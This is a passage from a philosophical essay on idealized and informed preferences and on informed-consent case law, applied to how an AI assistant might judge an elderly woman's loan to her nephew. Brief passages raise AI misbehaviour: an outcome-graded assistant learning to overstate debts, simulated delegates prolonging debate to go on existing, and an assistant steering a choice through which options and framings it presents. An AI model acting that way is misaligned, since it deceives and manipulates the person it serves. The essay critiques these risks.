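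Any conditions that accuracy doesn't settle need another justification. Carlsmith is drawn to the constitutive view but doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard of value. He considers whether the procedure for improving a person could be determined independently of their attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have once improved.

The question arises because people's beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so nobody can simply hold the values fixed while improving everything else. If a robot's programmers had written "maximize paperclips" in a dedicated slot, they could make the robot vastly more knowledgeable and then look in the slot to check that its goal was the same. On the constitutive view, a person's true values are whatever the idealization procedure produces, so we can't use them to check the procedure.

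Full information is the most promising procedure that doesn't refer to the person's attitudes. It stops people from pursuing their goals by mistaken means and leaves them nothing to find out. But some people would rather not know certain things, and it is unclear why their idealized selves should have to. A being that knew everything would also be so unlike the original person that we might doubt its authority. Carlsmith points out that we wouldn't decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had the intellect of a god. And if facts alone can't tell us what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't resolve a conflict between two things we want for their own sake. The procedure therefore needs further rules, such as how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, and whoever writes them has to make value judgments.

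We might instead choose the condition based on the person's *actual attitudes*, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. This fits the idea that a person's good should be their own, but people can be as conflicted about how to improve themselves as about anything else. It also gives some of their attitudes priority over others, which needs defending. Suppose someone wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and also wishes they didn't want this. Most of us would side with the wish, but both are desires, and that one is about the other doesn't show that it should take priority.

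A more serious problem is that people could never be mistaken about the right procedure, because whichever one they favoured would be right for them. Some people might favour a procedure that locked in their false beliefs early. We would want to say that they wouldn't choose it if they understood what it did, but that reply relies on hypothetical attitudes again. The philosopher Connie Rosati has proposed an intermediate view. As Sobel describes it, the conditions that count are those we find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. This rules out some bad procedures, but "sober and aware" is itself a condition, and we can ask what justifies it.

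The remaining option is to appeal to the person's *idealized attitudes*. The simplest version is circular, like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting method to choose one using the best voting method. We can avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure that people would approve of after going through it, but far too many procedures would qualify. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful, because the brainwashing led them to pursue the one thing they now think worth pursuing. Their gratitude results from the new values, so it can't show that those values are an improvement.

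A milder case is harder to judge. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has heard about this may not want to read it, but after reading it they would think it had helped them see the truth. Each judgment comes from the values the person holds at the time, and it would be arbitrary to prefer the egoist's just because it comes later.

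The hypothetical condition could also require somebody to check every step of the reasoning. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten approving each step. But he can't see why he should stop at ten copies, or why nobody should check the checkers. Scientists checking a result can stop once it is accurate enough. On the constitutive view, the copies have no such stopping point, because there is no independent answer for them to get close to.

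Carlsmith ends up treating his hypothetical selves as advisers he can listen to or ignore, and he thinks that by choosing he partly creates his own values. This is an appealing way to think about one's own life, but an assistant that followed it would have to leave the choice of adviser to the actual Ana, who is tired and has her nephew beside her.

### Conditions that outsiders can check

We could avoid some of these disputes by requiring only a minimum standard. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences. They propose instead that every system should be competent, and should pursue competence only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above that minimum, a system could adapt to the many values on which people reasonably differ.

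Kazeev and Phan compare this with coherent extrapolated volition, which they describe as "volitional all the way down". Its answers are right only if they match what humanity would want, so nobody can check an answer without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. But Kazeev and Phan point out that Yudkowsky already presupposes accuracy and competence when he asks what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Evaluators can test AI systems for both today. They can score a system's forecasts, for example by checking whether events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They can judge its business advice by whether the business survives, and its medical advice by whether patients recover, instead of by whether people liked the advice.

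This is a standard for AI systems, but we can adapt it to hypothetical people by using only conditions that we could check against facts independent of the person's verdict. We could check Ana's beliefs about the debts against the company's accounts. We could also check whether she can work out how much she would have to live on if the business failed. But we couldn't use any outside fact to establish that a more generous Ana would be a better judge.

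Conditions like these can't settle everything, as Kazeev and Phan recognize about competence. They say that the user's goal determines which outcome to measure, and that when the goal is in dispute, choosing it is a value trade-off that the minimum standard doesn't settle. Ana's goal may well be in dispute. The loan is probably a bad idea if she wants to keep her savings, but it may be a good one if she wants to give her nephew a last chance.

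Judging by outcomes can also reward deception. Patients may stick to a treatment more faithfully if someone exaggerates how well it works, and people may abandon a doomed business plan if an adviser leaves out certain facts. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that good results can't override. Without that limit, an assistant graded on Ana's finances could learn to overstate the debts. For the same reason, we shouldn't give the hypothetical Ana false beliefs, even if they would lead her to the choice that turned out best.

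Some critics would say that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are Western values that only look neutral. Kazeev and Phan admit that they speak from within a tradition and that relying on external benchmarks is itself a choice. They reply that these standards differ from others in how we find out whether a system meets them, since a belief about debts, for example, is true or false regardless of what most people would like it to be. This is a good reason to think that the standards are checkable, but it doesn't show that they are the ones that matter, because Ana's blood pressure is checkable too.

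### Candidate tests of admissibility

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any proposed condition.

1. *Accuracy*: would it give the person a truer grasp of what the options would be like? This is Sobel's test. Reading the company's accounts passes, and becoming more generous does not.
2. *Blindness*: could someone have chosen the condition without knowing which verdict it would produce? The developers who keep adding conditions until Ana refuses the loan fail this test, even if each condition sounds reasonable.
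3. *Outside check*: could someone else establish that the condition holds, and that it improves the person's judgment, without relying on the verdict itself? On the evidential view, we could look at how well people under that condition have judged similar cases whose outcomes we know.
4. *Prior approval*: would the person accept the condition before it changed them? This is a form of ratification, and it is worth more than approval afterwards, which even brainwashing can produce.
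5. *Sensitivity to content*: would the same process have worked whatever it was promoting? If Ana's nephew could have got her to agree to anything by crying, her agreement tells us little about the loan. Carlsmith notes that failing this test can't be decisive, because people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

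A condition can pass some of these tests and fail others. Reading the novel might give the altruist a more accurate idea of an egoist's life, and the novel has its effect through its content, but the altruist doesn't want to read it. Even the accounts could fail one test if Ana has told her assistant that she would rather not see them.

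## Full information and its critics

On full-information accounts, Ana would need much more than a look at the company's books. She would have to know everything relevant to her life and imagine it all clearly. Critics doubt that anyone could do this, or that a person who did would still be Ana in any sense that mattered.

### From Mill's judges to Railton's adviser

John Stuart Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better than others. To compare two, he proposed asking people who have experienced both and going by what all or nearly all of them prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. His judges are real people, and the majority decides if they disagree. Sobel finds the idea behind later full-information accounts in this test: if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, that one is better for them, whatever else is true of it. In these accounts,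 each person is the only judge of their own good, and the judge has to be hypothetical because nobody has experienced all the lives open to them.

Sidgwick's judge perfectly foresees the consequences of every choice and adequately imagines them. The foresight is intellectual and is roughly what later philosophers mean by *full* information, while the imagining is emotional and is what they mean by *vivid* information. Sidgwick did not finally accept this idea as a definition of a person's good, as Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), but it inspired John Rawls's view that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts.

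Fullness and vividness correct different faults. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Learning about the allergy would probably remove the desire. If the theory required only some facts, someone would have to decide which ones mattered, and they might leave out the allergy. A smoker who can recite the death rates and still wants a cigarette already knows the facts, but those facts need to become vivid enough to affect what the smoker wants.

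Richard Brandt turned these requirements into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they can affect the desire in question. Brandt required repetition because he thought people acquire many desires and aversions through conditioning, which a single thought won't undo. For example, a man bitten by a dog in childhood may have to remind himself, every time he meets a dog, how few of them bite, until the fear fades. A desire that survives this treatment counts as rational, and Brandt accepted that some desires may survive only because the person learned them so early. If Ana's parents taught her never to refuse family, and no amount of reflection weakens her aversion to refusing, that aversion counts as rational.

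Brandt also limited the procedure to facts supported by the science of the person's day and publicly available evidence. Those facts have to affect the person without the help of evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced moods or anyone's prestige. This requirement would keep Ana's nephew from influencing her while she reflects, and it excludes pressure more directly than most of the AI proposals do.

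Peter Railton's 1986 version has a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, that milk will probably make him feel worse, and that clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows all this and reasons without error, and asks what he would want the actual Lonnie to want. Philosophers call this second Lonnie an *ideal advisor*, an imagined, improved version of a person who advises the actual one. Railton asks for advice because an informed person's own desires may not suit an uninformed one. For example, someone who already knows when a film starts has no wish to look it up.

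Railton started from desires because he thought that a person's good must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. It seems odd to tell someone that a thing is good for them when they would never care about it, however much they learned.

### Hearing about a life and living it

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each argued that full information accounts require information that nobody could have. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) examines the ways an idealized person might get this information and concludes that the approach is "unworkable".

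Reports can tell people the salary, working hours and likely illnesses in a possible life, but Sobel holds that people have to live some lives to know what they are like. The philosopher L. A. Paul later made a similar argument about single choices. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul points out that nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one, so a human can't compare the two lives in advance. Paul's main real example is having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that people can't anticipate what parenthood will be like, and that it often reshapes their core preferences. A mother who reports that parenthood is wonderful may be judging it by standards she acquired by becoming a parent.

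The idealized person could instead live all the lives, one after another, but each life would affect how they experienced the next. Someone who has been a banker in London can't then learn what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community with no idea that other lives exist. Earlier lives would still affect later ones in any other order, and ten lives have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

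Sobel therefore considers wiping the person's memory after each life, so that they meet the next one fresh, and restoring all the memories at the end. But the person then judges the lives while remembering all of them at once, and remembering a life that way may be very different from living it. A monk's quiet years might seem dull to someone who also remembers being a racing driver, even though the monk was never bored. The sudden return of so many memories might also drive the person mad. We could stipulate that they stay sane, but perhaps nobody sufficiently like the original person could stay sane through this.

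Yudkowsky has questioned whether living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to supply it. He would rather use his present values to judge what addiction would be like than have the addict's craving count at full strength. This seems right about heroin but less so about parenthood, because someone who doesn't want children may have no present value that reflects what a child would come to mean to them. Most of us would probably trust the parent's new values more than the addict's. If so, we are relying on a view about which changes improve a person's judgment, and that view doesn't come from the experiences themselves.

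Sobel also objects that an idealized person would not give a single, consistent set of advice. People's standards change as they age, so a fully informed Ana of 68 might give different advice from a fully informed Ana of 80. Picking one of them would be arbitrary, and if we combine their advice, we have to decide how much weight each gets. A possible reply is that a theory shouldn't be more precise than its subject. We would distrust a definition of "heap" that gave a firm yes or no for every pile of sand. Similarly, if some informed Anas favour the loan while others oppose it, perhaps neither choice is better for her. That may be a good answer for a theory of well-being, but Ana's assistant still has to decide whether to send the money.

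Sobel worries that someone who had known every possible height of experience might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Heathwood describes an ideal advisor who finds our ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wishes us ill. Stipulating that the advisor wants only what is good for us would make the theory circular, because it would define a person's good as what someone who wants that person's good would want for them.

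Yudkowsky's reply uses the finding from behavioural economics that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An advisor who has known the best of human experience would see every ordinary life as an enormous loss. Yudkowsky would have the advisor compare outcomes directly, not as gains and losses from its own position, and would give it an accurate model of how the actual person would feel. It could then see that a modest improvement would delight them. The correction is sensible, but it requires someone to decide that loss aversion is a distortion and not part of what the person values.

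These objections are strongest against a theory that has to rank every life a person could lead. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends them against several objections, including the objection that nobody could feasibly reconstruct a person's informed preferences. Ana's question is also much narrower than the ones that trouble Sobel. She has to compare lending her savings with keeping them, and by 68 she has probably been short of money and disappointed a relative before.

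### Whether the verdict would still be hers

Connie Rosati's 1995 objection would remain even if one person could take in all the information. Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, reports that one of her arguments starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what they care about. To understand a life from the inside, a judge would have to see it as the person living it does, with that person's sensitivities and blind spots. A timid person and a bold one notice different things about the same risk. A judge who could take up both points of view, and thousands of others, would no longer have Ana's character, so it is unclear why this judge's preferences should have any authority over her.

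Rosati turns the usual motive for these theories against them. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, says the intuition behind desire-based accounts is that we shouldn't measure a person's life by ends completely alien to their own. A defender can repeat Sobel's reply to Enoch, that learning more doesn't usually alienate people from what they come to want. A novelist can also understand a murderer's point of view without adopting it, so perhaps a judge with a good enough memory could understand many lives and stay the same person. This is convincing for small additions but less so for thousands of lives, because something has to determine how the judge weighs them all, and Ana's present character may not determine how to weigh most of them.

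Rosati also argues that full-information accounts can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives, and a person's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that we can count a person's ideals among their motives. If Ana wishes she could say no to her family, the hypothetical Ana should have this wish as well as the habit of giving in. This includes the ideal in the hypothetical, but we still need to know how much it should count against a habit that is usually stronger.

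Don Loeb argued, also in 1995, that defenders of these theories have two conflicting aims. They want to tie a person's good to the person's motives, and they also want to improve those motives. If we improve Ana's motives only slightly, they are clearly still her own but may include serious mistakes. Improving them further removes the mistakes, but also removes much of the reason for caring that the motives started out as hers. Sobel's later appeal to accuracy eases this conflict only where an improvement does no more than correct the person's understanding of their options.

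Loeb also had practical objections. Learning enough could take lifetimes. Brandt keeps the task manageable by limiting the facts to the science of the day, but this makes a person's good depend on when they live. Cigarettes could then have been good for a smoker in 1920 and bad for someone with the same body and tastes a century later.

Heathwood thinks we can avoid these problems by not idealizing at all. On his view, eating the cherry pie is good *in itself* for someone who badly wants it, but bad for them overall because the allergic reaction will frustrate many of their other desires, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. This explanation of why they shouldn't eat the pie doesn't require guessing what a fully informed version of them would want, and it holds even if that version would still want the pie. Similarly, Ana's loan would satisfy her strong desire to help her nephew,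 but might frustrate hundreds of later desires that cost money to satisfy.

This alternative is attractive for an AI system because the system doesn't have to construct a hypothetical person. But it still needs the same facts, since it can't count the frustrated desires without knowing about the debts. It also has to predict desires that Ana doesn't have yet, including any that the loan itself would cause. If losing the money led her to want very little, fewer of her later desires would go unsatisfied, and the loan would look better than it should.

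### The same facts in different forms

In a 1988 paper, David Velleman criticized Brandt's procedure for assuming that there is an ideally vivid way to represent each fact. He argued that people can represent the same fact vividly in many ways, and that these ways affect their desires differently.

Suppose three in ten businesses like the nephew's fail within a year. Ana could read that three in ten fail or that seven in ten survive. She could see a photograph of an elderly woman wearing a coat indoors, or one of a young man taking down his shop sign. She might lend after one photograph and refuse after the other, though neither misleads her about the risk. Brandt's ban on evaluative language doesn't prevent this, because the photographs contain no words. His demand for repetition makes the problem worse, since someone has to decide how often she looks at each.

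Showing Ana everything would not solve this, because she would still see it in some order and for some length of time. It is better to present both outcomes in the same medium and in equal detail, then vary the order and the wording. If Ana refuses the loan every time, the choice of presentation hardly matters. If her answer keeps changing, information alone has not determined what she wants, and whoever picks the final presentation is choosing for her.

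### A parliament of simulated selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten coherent extrapolated volition, which might have to extrapolate each individual's volition before combining them into humanity's. They noted that an account of what a person's good consists in must be right in every case, whereas an AI system only needs evidence of what is good for someone and can be useful even if it sometimes errs.

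Their model borrows an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting at different times in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions become delegates in a parliament, where they vote on what the actual person should do and trade votes with each other. Suppose Ana's parliament must decide on the loan and on whether she should move nearer to her sister. A delegate who lent the money and lost it may care a lot about the loan and hardly at all about the move. She can trade her vote on the move for votes against the loan, so the outcome depends on how strongly delegates feel as well as how many are on each side.

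The parliament offers a way to combine the many voices that Sobel objected to. Because each delegate lives only one life, none of them needs amnesia or goes mad when the memories return.

However, no delegate can compare their own life with all the others, and each may overrate or underrate what they happen to know. Someone also has to choose the delegates. If eight of Ana's ten delegates come from futures in which the business failed, she probably won't lend the money. Muehlhauser and Williamson noted an extreme case: if most possible lives would drive a person insane, most delegates chosen at random would be insane. Choosing delegates in proportion to how likely their futures are would be fairer, but then the forecast for the business would determine much of what the parliament was supposed to decide.

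The delegates might not represent the actual person faithfully either. Readers of the proposal suggested that the delegates could prolong the debate to go on existing, or argue for whichever life would make the person most like them. One reader asked why a vote should settle a conflict within a person when few people think it conclusively settles how to compare different people's welfare. Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that delegates used to a far better life might still think the actual person better off dead, and that sufficiently detailed simulations might themselves deserve moral consideration. The parliament may well improve a forecast of what Ana would endorse, but its verdict depends on seats and voting rules that someone other than Ana has chosen.

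### Information within reach

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus defends a much less demanding standard, *moderate idealization*, on which the hypothetical person reasons well but has only the information and abilities that the actual person could manage. Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, explains this by distinguishing between there *being* a reason to do something and a person *having* that reason. Gaus imagines someone at a bridge that looks unsafe. If the bridge is in fact sound, there is a reason to cross it, and a civil engineer who has just finished studying it has that reason, but an ordinary traveller doesn't.

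Gaus says that a person has a reason if they would find it after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning with the available information, a standard he accepts is vague. Tyndal thinks the vagueness is tolerable for reasoning but not for information, because it matters which facts a person looks at. Someone who has spent six hours reading Wikipedia has taken in plenty of information but still has no excuse for ignoring a voicemail. Tyndal therefore proposes that we can expect people to take account of a fact only if it is relevant and reasonably accessible. The traveller need not study goat herding, which is irrelevant, or take a degree in civil engineering before crossing, since that knowledge is not reasonably accessible.

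Tyndal rejects defining what is reasonable by how hard a person has looked, because people can search diligently and still miss the one fact that matters, or not know that there is anything to look for. For example, a woman whose father has been in good health has no special reason to expect that an unheard voicemail is about his being in hospital.

Shared standards give a more definite answer in some cases. Tyndal imagines Susan, who can't decide between two houses and tosses a coin. The house she buys has mould that a licensed inspector would easily have found. American buyers normally hire an inspector, so Susan had a reason not to buy that house even though she didn't know it. In another version, she hires an inspector, but chemicals from an old spill at a nearby laundry have corroded the water line. She would have needed an environmental report and a survey of the neighbours to suspect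 this, and buyers aren't expected to go that far. So there was a reason not to buy the house, but Susan didn't have that reason.

Moderate idealization avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections, because Susan doesn't have to live any other lives or become a different person to read an inspector's report. Tyndal also thinks it guards against a kind of authoritarianism, in which we demand that people act on reasons they could not have been expected to find. But it is a poor definition of what is *good* for someone, because the water line leaks whether or not Susan could have known. Loeb's example of the smoker in 1920 shows the same problem.

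It works better as a condition on endorsement, but an AI assistant changes what counts as accessible. Tyndal points out that anyone with internet access can already reach more facts than they could ever process, so requiring the hypothetical person to know everything within reach would move us back towards full information. An assistant that can read ten years of accounts in a few seconds makes the problem worse, so the relevance condition has to exclude more facts. If the assistant already knows that the water line leaks, that fact is within Susan's reach, because the assistant can tell her.

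For the loan, the hypothetical Ana should know what the business owes, which creditors would be paid before her, whether it makes a profit, what her nephew plans to do with the money, and what she would have to live on if he never repaid it. A careful lender would ask for these facts, and they resemble what consent law calls material information, which someone in her position would be likely to consider significant. She doesn't need a course in accounting, a forensic audit or the experience of going bankrupt. She should get the facts in a short, plainly written statement, with a monthly budget for each outcome, so that "most of my savings" becomes a definite amount for food and heating. She should also picture the business closing because she refused, in as much detail as she pictures her own losses. The assistant should then consider whether her answer would change if she read about the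 two outcomes in the opposite order. If it would, the assistant knows only what she would say after one particular presentation, and should not report this as what an informed Ana wants.

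## What informed-consent law asks about hypothetical choices

Judges have long had to work out what someone would have chosen with better information, because patients sue doctors who failed to warn them of risks. In a typical case, a patient agreed to an operation, suffered an injury the surgeon hadn't warned them about, and says they would have refused if they had known the risk.

The judge must then answer two separate questions. The *disclosure* question is what the doctor should have told the patient, and the *causation* question is whether the patient would have decided differently after hearing it. A doctor who wrongly kept quiet may owe the patient nothing if the patient would have gone ahead anyway. In Ana's case, the disclosure question is which facts belong in the hypothetical, and the causation question is what she would say once she had them.

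### Which facts the doctor has to mention

In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. Spence knew the operation carried a risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%, but he didn't mention it. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell out of bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. Spence thought it bad practice to warn patients about the risk, partly because a warning might put them off surgery they needed.

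In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required doctors to disclose material information, meaning whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider significant. This includes the dangers of the treatment, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment. Most American courts at the time would have asked whether doctors customarily disclosed a risk. The court rejected that standard because, although doctors know best how often an operation causes paralysis, the patient is entitled to decide whether to take the chance.

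The court refused to require "full" disclosure because it thought doctors couldn't realistically discuss every remote risk and patients generally don't need them to. Doctors can also leave out dangers that most people know about, such as infection, and those the patient has already discovered. But even a very small risk can be material if it is a risk of death or serious disability.

The court said that doctors would ideally disclose whatever the particular patient would find significant. It didn't require this, because doctors could hardly know what that was. That reason is weaker for an assistant that has read several years of Ana's messages.

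British law moved the same way much later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. Women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. In fewer than 0.1% of those cases, a trapped umbilical cord causes brain damage or death. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't usually mention these risks, because she thought that most women would ask for a caesarean if told, and that caesareans weren't in their interests. During the birth in 1999, the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy.

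The Supreme Court held that McLellan should have warned her. It adopted an addition from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which a woman already blind in one eye had anxiously questioned her surgeon about complications. A risk is now material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A risk's percentage alone can't determine whether it is material, because its importance also depends on how it would affect the patient's life, how much they want the benefits, and what alternatives they have. One of the judges, Lady Hale, pointed out that a woman may value natural birth enough to accept its risks, or may give it up to avoid them, whatever medical opinion says.

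Judges have a more practical purpose than defining a person's good, so they can ask for much less than full-information accounts do. The High Court of Australia explained in *Wallace v Kam* (2013) that the duty to warn exists to equip patients to make a choice that is theirs. Too much information can defeat this purpose. The UK Supreme Court said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical details they can't be expected to grasp, or by routinely having them sign a form.

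### Who decides which options to mention

Patients also need to know about alternative treatments, but doctors have kept more control over that information. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a 39-year-old man who went to hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and she hadn't clearly diagnosed a condition they would treat. He had a cardiac arrest and died the day after he went home. His family argued that if she had mentioned the drugs, he would have taken them and lived.

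The court decided for the hospital. It held that a doctor doesn't have to mention a treatment she considers unreasonable for the patient, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor reasonably rules out six. She must explain only the remaining four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. The judges thought that a duty to mention all ten might require her to offer treatments she considered inappropriate and might give the patient too much to take in.

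The patient's concerns therefore determine which risks matter, but the profession largely determines which options the patient hears about. This gives doctors considerable influence, since patients can't choose a treatment they have never heard of. Ana's assistant would have the same influence if it asked her only whether to lend the money, and never suggested lending a tenth as much or asking for the business's van as security. It might answer both "Would she lend?" and "Would she refuse?" correctly and still miss what she would most like to do. A doctor who leaves out an option can at least be held to the standards of her profession, but developers of a general assistant would have to find a comparable outside standard, perhaps the one that applies to financial advisers.

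### Patients who don't want to know, and doctors who don't want to tell

A patient may decline to hear about the risks, which the UK Supreme Court compared to throwing away a medicine's information leaflet. The doctor can then rely on the patient's actual consent, without working out what the patient would have said if better informed. By analogy, if Ana says she would rather not see the accounts, her assistant has some reason to respect that choice as well as her choice about the loan.

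Doctors can withhold information on their own initiative only when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, or when disclosing a risk would seriously harm the patient's health. For instance, the D.C. Circuit accepted that some patients might become too distraught to make a rational decision. Both courts added that doctors can't use this second exception just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctors think best. The D.C. Circuit feared that the exception would otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself". The exception clearly does not allow McLellan's policy of saying nothing because women would ask for caesareans.

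The same limit seems right for an AI system, so Ana's assistant shouldn't leave out the debts to stop her from worrying, even if it judges the loan to be a good idea. Her worry is part of an informed decision because the debts make it less likely that she will get her money back.

In *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001), Justice Michael Kirby of the High Court of Australia considered several practical objections to a strict duty to warn: doctors have little time, some patients would rather trust them than hear about rare complications, and nobody has objectively established that warnings about slight risks do any good. He also mentioned the argument that patients usually accept slight risks when told about them. He kept the rule because it makes hurried doctors stop and talk, and because doctors sometimes have their own interests in recommending one procedure over another. These reasons hold even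 if most patients don't change their minds.

### What would have happened after a proper warning

To answer the causation question, judges have to specify which conversation between doctor and patient they are imagining. Montgomery lost her case at trial partly because the judge wrongly asked how she would have reacted to news of a tiny risk of grave injury to her baby. He found that she would not have chosen a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court instead asked how she would have reacted if she had been told of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, and what that could involve, without being pressured to accept the doctor's recommendation. It concluded that she would then probably have had the caesarean.

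So the court's hypothetical had a condition about information and also one about influence, and most of the AI proposals lack the second. The court only needed to imagine Montgomery, no cleverer and with the same values, having the conversation she should have had.

The best evidence came from McLellan, who testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if she had known about the risk. McLellan had kept quiet because she expected the information to change her patients' minds. Similarly, if Ana's nephew has hidden the debts because he thinks she would refuse to lend, his silence is evidence that she would refuse. He could be wrong, but he has known her all his life and has a lot to lose by misjudging her.

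Courts also have to decide whose reaction to imagine, and they have adopted three different tests.

#### The prudent person

The *objective test*, which the D.C. Circuit adopted, depends on what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with suitable information. In Canterbury's case, the question is whether a prudent young man in severe pain would have accepted a 1% risk of paralysis. The appeals court didn't answer this question and sent the case back for a new trial.

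The court chose this test because it distrusted patients' own accounts of what they would have done. An injured patient can only guess, and knowing about the injury may affect the guess. The court didn't want doctors to be at the mercy of a patient's "hindsight and bitterness". The patient could still testify, but the testimony wouldn't dominate the findings.

But the test may give the wrong answer for anyone with unusual priorities. The same court said that patients may decide about treatment for any reason that appeals to them, yet its test allows compensation only for those whose decision a prudent person would have shared. Nelson and Caulfield's *You Can't Get There from Here* quotes a description of surveys about throat cancer in which 20% of patients would choose radiotherapy over surgery, which offers a markedly better chance of survival but takes away normal speech. If we decided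 that a prudent person would choose surgery and applied that answer to everyone, we would be wrong about one patient in five.

#### This particular patient

Australian judges use a *subjective test*, meaning they ask what the particular patient would have done if properly warned. Patricia Percival, an experienced nurse with a doctorate in nursing, had surgery to realign her jaw and afterwards had lasting pain in the joint. Her surgeon had not properly warned her of this complication. An expert put the risk between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 6,000. She answered "Never. Never." when the surgeon's lawyer suggested that she would have gone ahead even if warned.

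The trial judge didn't believe her, and the High Court of Australia upheld his finding. She had badly wanted a good result, the risk was very small, and she had been willing to have a general anaesthetic, whose dangers she knew from her work. She also gave this evidence only after her lawyers called her back to the witness box to fill a gap in her case. The judges disagreed about whether the risk was material. In *Rogers v Whitaker* the risk was smaller, about 1 in 14,000, but that patient stood to lose her only good eye and had repeatedly asked about complications.

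Percival may well have been sincere. Justice Michael McHugh thought that most people who sue after an injury genuinely believe they would have refused. Chief Justice Murray Gleeson described another effect of hindsight. At a trial, everyone is thinking about the one risk that came about, but before the operation that risk was only one of many, and the patient also had strong reasons to go ahead. Justice Ian Callinan thought Percival could honestly have said only that perhaps she might not have had the surgery.

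The High Court also quoted an English judge who would give such testimony more weight if the patient had firm religious beliefs or family circumstances that explained the choice, or if they had said the same thing soon after the operation, when they weren't thinking about a claim for damages.

New South Wales' *Civil Liability Act 2002* has a blunter rule against hindsight. The court must still decide what this particular person would have done, but it can't consider anything the person said about it after the injury, unless the statement goes against their own interests. A patient therefore can't rely on a later remark that they would have refused the operation, though a remark that they would have had it anyway can count against them. Cockburn and Madden (2010), in *Proof of causation in informed consent cases*, found that the change had made less practical difference than people expected.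 Courts can still consider what patients did and believed beforehand, and what other people say about them. Cockburn and Madden thought that statistics about patients' choices might become more important.

The subjective test concerns the right person, but there is often only weak evidence about them. McHugh acknowledged that what a reasonable person would have done will almost always be the most important factor in deciding whether to believe the patient. So when there is little other evidence, the subjective test may give much the same results as the objective one.

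#### A reasonable person with this patient's concerns

The Supreme Court of Canada tried to find a middle way in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980). According to McGivern and Ivolgina's *Legal Liability in Informed Consent Cases* (2013), Reibl had an operation solely to reduce his risk of a later stroke. A stroke during or just after the operation left him partly paralysed and unable to work. His pension would have become payable after another 18 months of work.

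Under Canada's *modified objective test*, judges ask what a reasonable person in the patient's circumstances would have done. For example, a reasonable person might have an operation now if they had nothing to lose by it, or wait if they were 18 months from a pension. But the patient's concerns must themselves be reasonable.

The court returned to the test in *Arndt v. Smith* (1997). A woman caught chickenpox while pregnant, and her daughter was born with injuries from it. She said she would have ended the pregnancy if her doctor had told her of the risk. The trial judge disagreed, because she had planned the pregnancy, wanted the baby and distrusted mainstream medicine, and because the risk was small and doctors would have advised against an abortion. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her claim. Justice Peter Cory wrote that the imagined reasonable person should have the patient's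 "reasonable beliefs, fears, desires and expectations".

Nelson and Caulfield object that some reasonable women would have ended the pregnancy and others would have continued it. If so, we can't work out what this woman would have done by imagining a reasonable one. They also think the court chose arbitrarily which of her attitudes to count, since it relied on her distrust of medicine but gave no comparable weight to the fear she would reasonably have felt for the baby. More generally, they argue that autonomy includes the freedom to make bad decisions, so a test that ignores unreasonable ones doesn't fully protect it.

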